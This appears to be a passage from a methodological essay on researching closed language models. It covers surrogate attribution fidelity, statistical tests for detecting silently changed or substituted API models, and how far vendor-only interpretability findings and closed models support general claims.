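The paper's main claim is that models that give the same answer often differ in the reasons for it. The figures 0.718 and 0.451 are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't establish this, even though it seems to.

Suppose two models each give average log-odds of +5 to questions whose correct answer is "true" and −5 to the others, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group, and that the two models' log-odds are uncorrelated within each group. The correlation over all the questions is 25/(25 + 4) = 0.86, so r² is 0.74. The models appear to agree closely on their confidence, but they agree only on which answer is right. Most of this effect cancels in attributions, because they are differences between two log-odds for the same question.

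Chlenski and colleagues removed it by looking at questions with the same correct answer.

| Questions included | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap narrows for "true" questions and disappears for "false" ones. It reverses when both models answer correctly, but that comparison has its own bias because keeping only correct answers to "true" questions removes every negative log-odds value, and the narrower range lowers the correlation. The researchers present the reversal as a diagnostic, and it does not show that models agree more on reasons than on confidence.

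The finding on attribution fidelity still holds, whatever figure it is compared with: one model's attributions typically account for less than half of the variation in another's. Prediction fidelity remains useful for choosing a surrogate, because the pairs of models with high prediction fidelity also tended to have high attribution fidelity (a rank correlation of 0.94), but it can't replace the attribution test.

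### When Qwen can explain GPT-4o

An average of 0.45 could mean a surrogate is mediocre on every prompt, or good on some and useless on others. Chlenski and colleagues examined this with Qwen2.5-14B as the surrogate and GPT-4o as the target. For each question, they found the passage sentence whose deletion most reduced Qwen's support for its own answer. They then sorted the questions by the size of that reduction, using no information from GPT-4o.

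In the third of questions where Qwen's answer depends most heavily on one sentence, Qwen and GPT-4o have the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. In that top third, picking a sentence at random would match GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. Matching words without a model would therefore achieve much of the agreement, but Qwen clearly does better.

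The pattern held for all six hosted targets, and with Llama-3.1-8B as the surrogate. Sorting the questions by the surrogate's confidence didn't help. A model can be sure of its answer without relying on any one sentence, for example when the answer is "false" because the passage never mentions the thing in question.

This gives auditors a usable rule for deciding when to trust a surrogate, but the rule fails when the surrogate is right and the target is wrong. In those cases, Qwen and the target shared the most influential sentence in only 40% to 49% of the top-third questions, no more often than in the rest. This is a serious limitation because auditors usually want to explain a closed model's mistakes.

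Even a perfect attribution match would show only that the surrogate and the closed model rely on the same parts of the input. Two models can rely on the same sentence but process it through different steps, as the transformer and Mamba did when they continued a repeated sequence. High attribution fidelity is therefore no evidence that the closed model shares the surrogate's circuits or computational class.

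### Detecting a changed or substituted model

The surrogate study also shows that a closed model can change during research. When Chlenski and colleagues ran Gemini five more times, the five runs gave identical results, but these correlated at only 0.925 with results from about two months earlier. The median attribution fidelity over all pairs hardly changed (0.456 instead of 0.451), but a claim about Gemini alone might have changed.

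Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. The researcher sends the same prompts to a reference and to the API, samples several completions from each, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. To compare two completions, she counts the positions at which they have the same token. Her statistic is

D = (average match within the reference set) + (average match within the API set) − 2 × (average match between the sets).

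If completions match at 12 of 50 positions within each set and at 9 between the sets, D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to 0. To test whether 6 is unusually large, the tester pools the completions, divides them at random into two new sets and recomputes D, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of these random divisions that give a D of at least 6.

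The researcher sets the false alarm rate of such a test, often at 5%, but the rate of missed changes depends on the change and the number of samples. With 25 prompts and 10 completions per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test detected a typical distortion 77.4% of the time. The distortions included quantisation and watermarking. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In a harder version that compares characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama series, where it caught about three in four.

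In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta published, at both full and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A closed model has no published weights to use as the reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), for instance, compares an API with an authentic copy on the researcher's own machine, which nobody outside the vendor can do for GPT or Claude. Outside researchers can only compare an API's outputs with its earlier ones, or a reseller's API with the official one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test to compare a reseller with the official API and found that the reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" both differed from the official versions. It also warns that passing the test doesn't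 certify a reseller, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

A researcher who tests an unchanged model every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year, so repeated testing needs a stricter threshold. It also needs to be cheap, and later methods were designed to cost less. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability method sends the letter "x", requests one token, and averages each candidate token's log-probability over repeated requests. A permutation test then compares the averages from two periods. On a benchmark of small changes, such as brief fine-tuning, the method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test, and hourly testing for a year would cost about $0.14 rather than $146.

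Log-probability tracking of 189 endpoints over more than four months flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about a 10% chance of a change during a six-week experiment on one endpoint. The tracking found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but it covered only 6.9 years combined, so a true rate of up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year is still plausible. The detection threshold was deliberately high, so smaller changes could have gone undetected. None of the providers contacted confirmed a particular change, although one said it makes changes regularly.

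*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model when its API returns only text. The researchers look for short prompts that give more than one answer at temperature 0 because two or more tokens are nearly tied, like "know" and "have" in the earlier greedy runs. They record 50 answers to each prompt and later check whether the same tokens still occur. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

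For a prompt with two equally likely answers, three new samples from an unchanged model will miss one of the answers with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, so treating every missing token as a change would cause frequent false alarms. With ten samples, the probability falls to 0.2%. If the model now gives only one of the two answers, the test fails to detect this only if all 50 original samples were that same answer, which is practically impossible. Chauvin and colleagues use three samples but average over five prompts and look for shifts that last at least four days.

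Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A researcher who repeated an old experiment under the old name would have been testing the replacement. The method failed on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models at Amazon Bedrock, where the host hides the reasoning, including the first token.

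Changes that affect only some requests are harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2025 fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks although it affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its peak. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual responses that are very unlikely under the claimed model instead of comparing averages. In the company's own evaluation, it detected substitution even at low rates, without flagging hosts that served the claimed model with different settings.

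Other tools try to identify a model instead of detecting change. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy from eight queries. Such a tool can expose a crude swap, but it is less suited to detecting an update within one endpoint that the vendor considers the same model. The same paper reports that Cai and colleagues judged software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions.

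None of these tests shows whether a change came from new weights, a new system prompt or new servers. For a study of a reasoning method, that often doesn't matter. The researcher can run a change test at the start, middle and end of the study. She can also alternate calls with and without the method, so that any change affects both conditions equally. If she instead collects all the baseline results in March and all the others in May, a vendor's update could look like a gain from her method.

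### Findings that laboratories report about their own models

Vendors can do white-box research on models whose internals nobody else can access. In 2024, for example, Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders can read the method and the examples but can't check the model for those features.

Outside researchers can repeat the method on open models. In the Pythia and Mamba comparison described earlier, sparse autoencoders found many matching features in the two architectures, which supports the general claim that language models contain such features. It doesn't confirm any particular feature reported in Claude. Failing to find that feature in an open model wouldn't refute the report either, because the open model may be less capable and because two autoencoders trained on the same model don't learn exactly the same features.

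Outsiders can also test what a finding predicts about behaviour. If a laboratory reports that one internal direction controls refusals in several languages, they can use the API to check whether a prompt that weakens refusals in English also weakens them in French. A failed prediction would be stronger evidence against the finding than a successful one would be for it, because quite different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

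Anthropic's global-workspace result of July 2026 raises the same issues. In cognitive science, a global workspace is a shared store of limited capacity whose contents many specialised processes can use. To repeat the result on an open model, a team would have to say in advance which measurements distinguish a workspace from an ordinary residual stream, which all the layers share. The team would also have to show that the proposed workspace holds only a small part of what the model represents, that changing its contents affects several unrelated tasks, and that changing other activations by the same amount doesn't. Until others repeat such a result on independent open models, it supports a claim only about the models Anthropic examined. Repeating it on another transformer would still leave open whether a state-space model has anything similar.

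Vendors could make their findings easier to check without releasing their main models. They could run the same analysis on an open model and publish the code and activations, which would let others look for mistakes in the method. They could also let an outside team choose new prompts and predict the results before the vendor runs the experiment. This would test whether the finding holds beyond the examples in the paper.

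### Do closed models strengthen a generality claim?

There is a good case for including closed models. Many people use them, so a claim about "language models in use" that rests only on open models leaves out much of the population it describes. Closed models may also be more capable than any open model a university can run, and a method that works on small models can fail on large ones. Finally, researchers can't see a closed model's internals, so they can't adjust a black-box method to them, which removes one way of fitting the method to the test.

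The argument against relying on closed models is that outside researchers can't tell how much new evidence each one adds. Two models from different vendors may share training data or a teacher model, which could explain cases like the matching errors of the Google and Writer models. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a hidden system prompt or safety filter may have changed the output. Once the vendor retires the model, outside researchers can't run more tests to check these explanations.

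Whether closed models are useful evidence depends on the claim. A claim about an answering procedure that people will use on commercial products should be tested on closed models, and a failure in a careful test counts against it whatever the model's architecture. For a claim about computational classes, closed models don't add to the number of classes tested, however many vendors the researcher includes. A white-box method can't be tested on closed models without the vendor's help, and good results on an open surrogate can't replace that test.

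For claims about families, the researcher can report a range. Suppose a procedure works in five independent open families and on closed models from three more vendors. The lower bound on the success rate is 69% if the closed models are all separate families, which makes eight successes, but stays at 55% if all three descend from families already in the sample. Reporting both figures, with separate results for open and closed models, lets readers see how much the claim depends on information only the vendors have.
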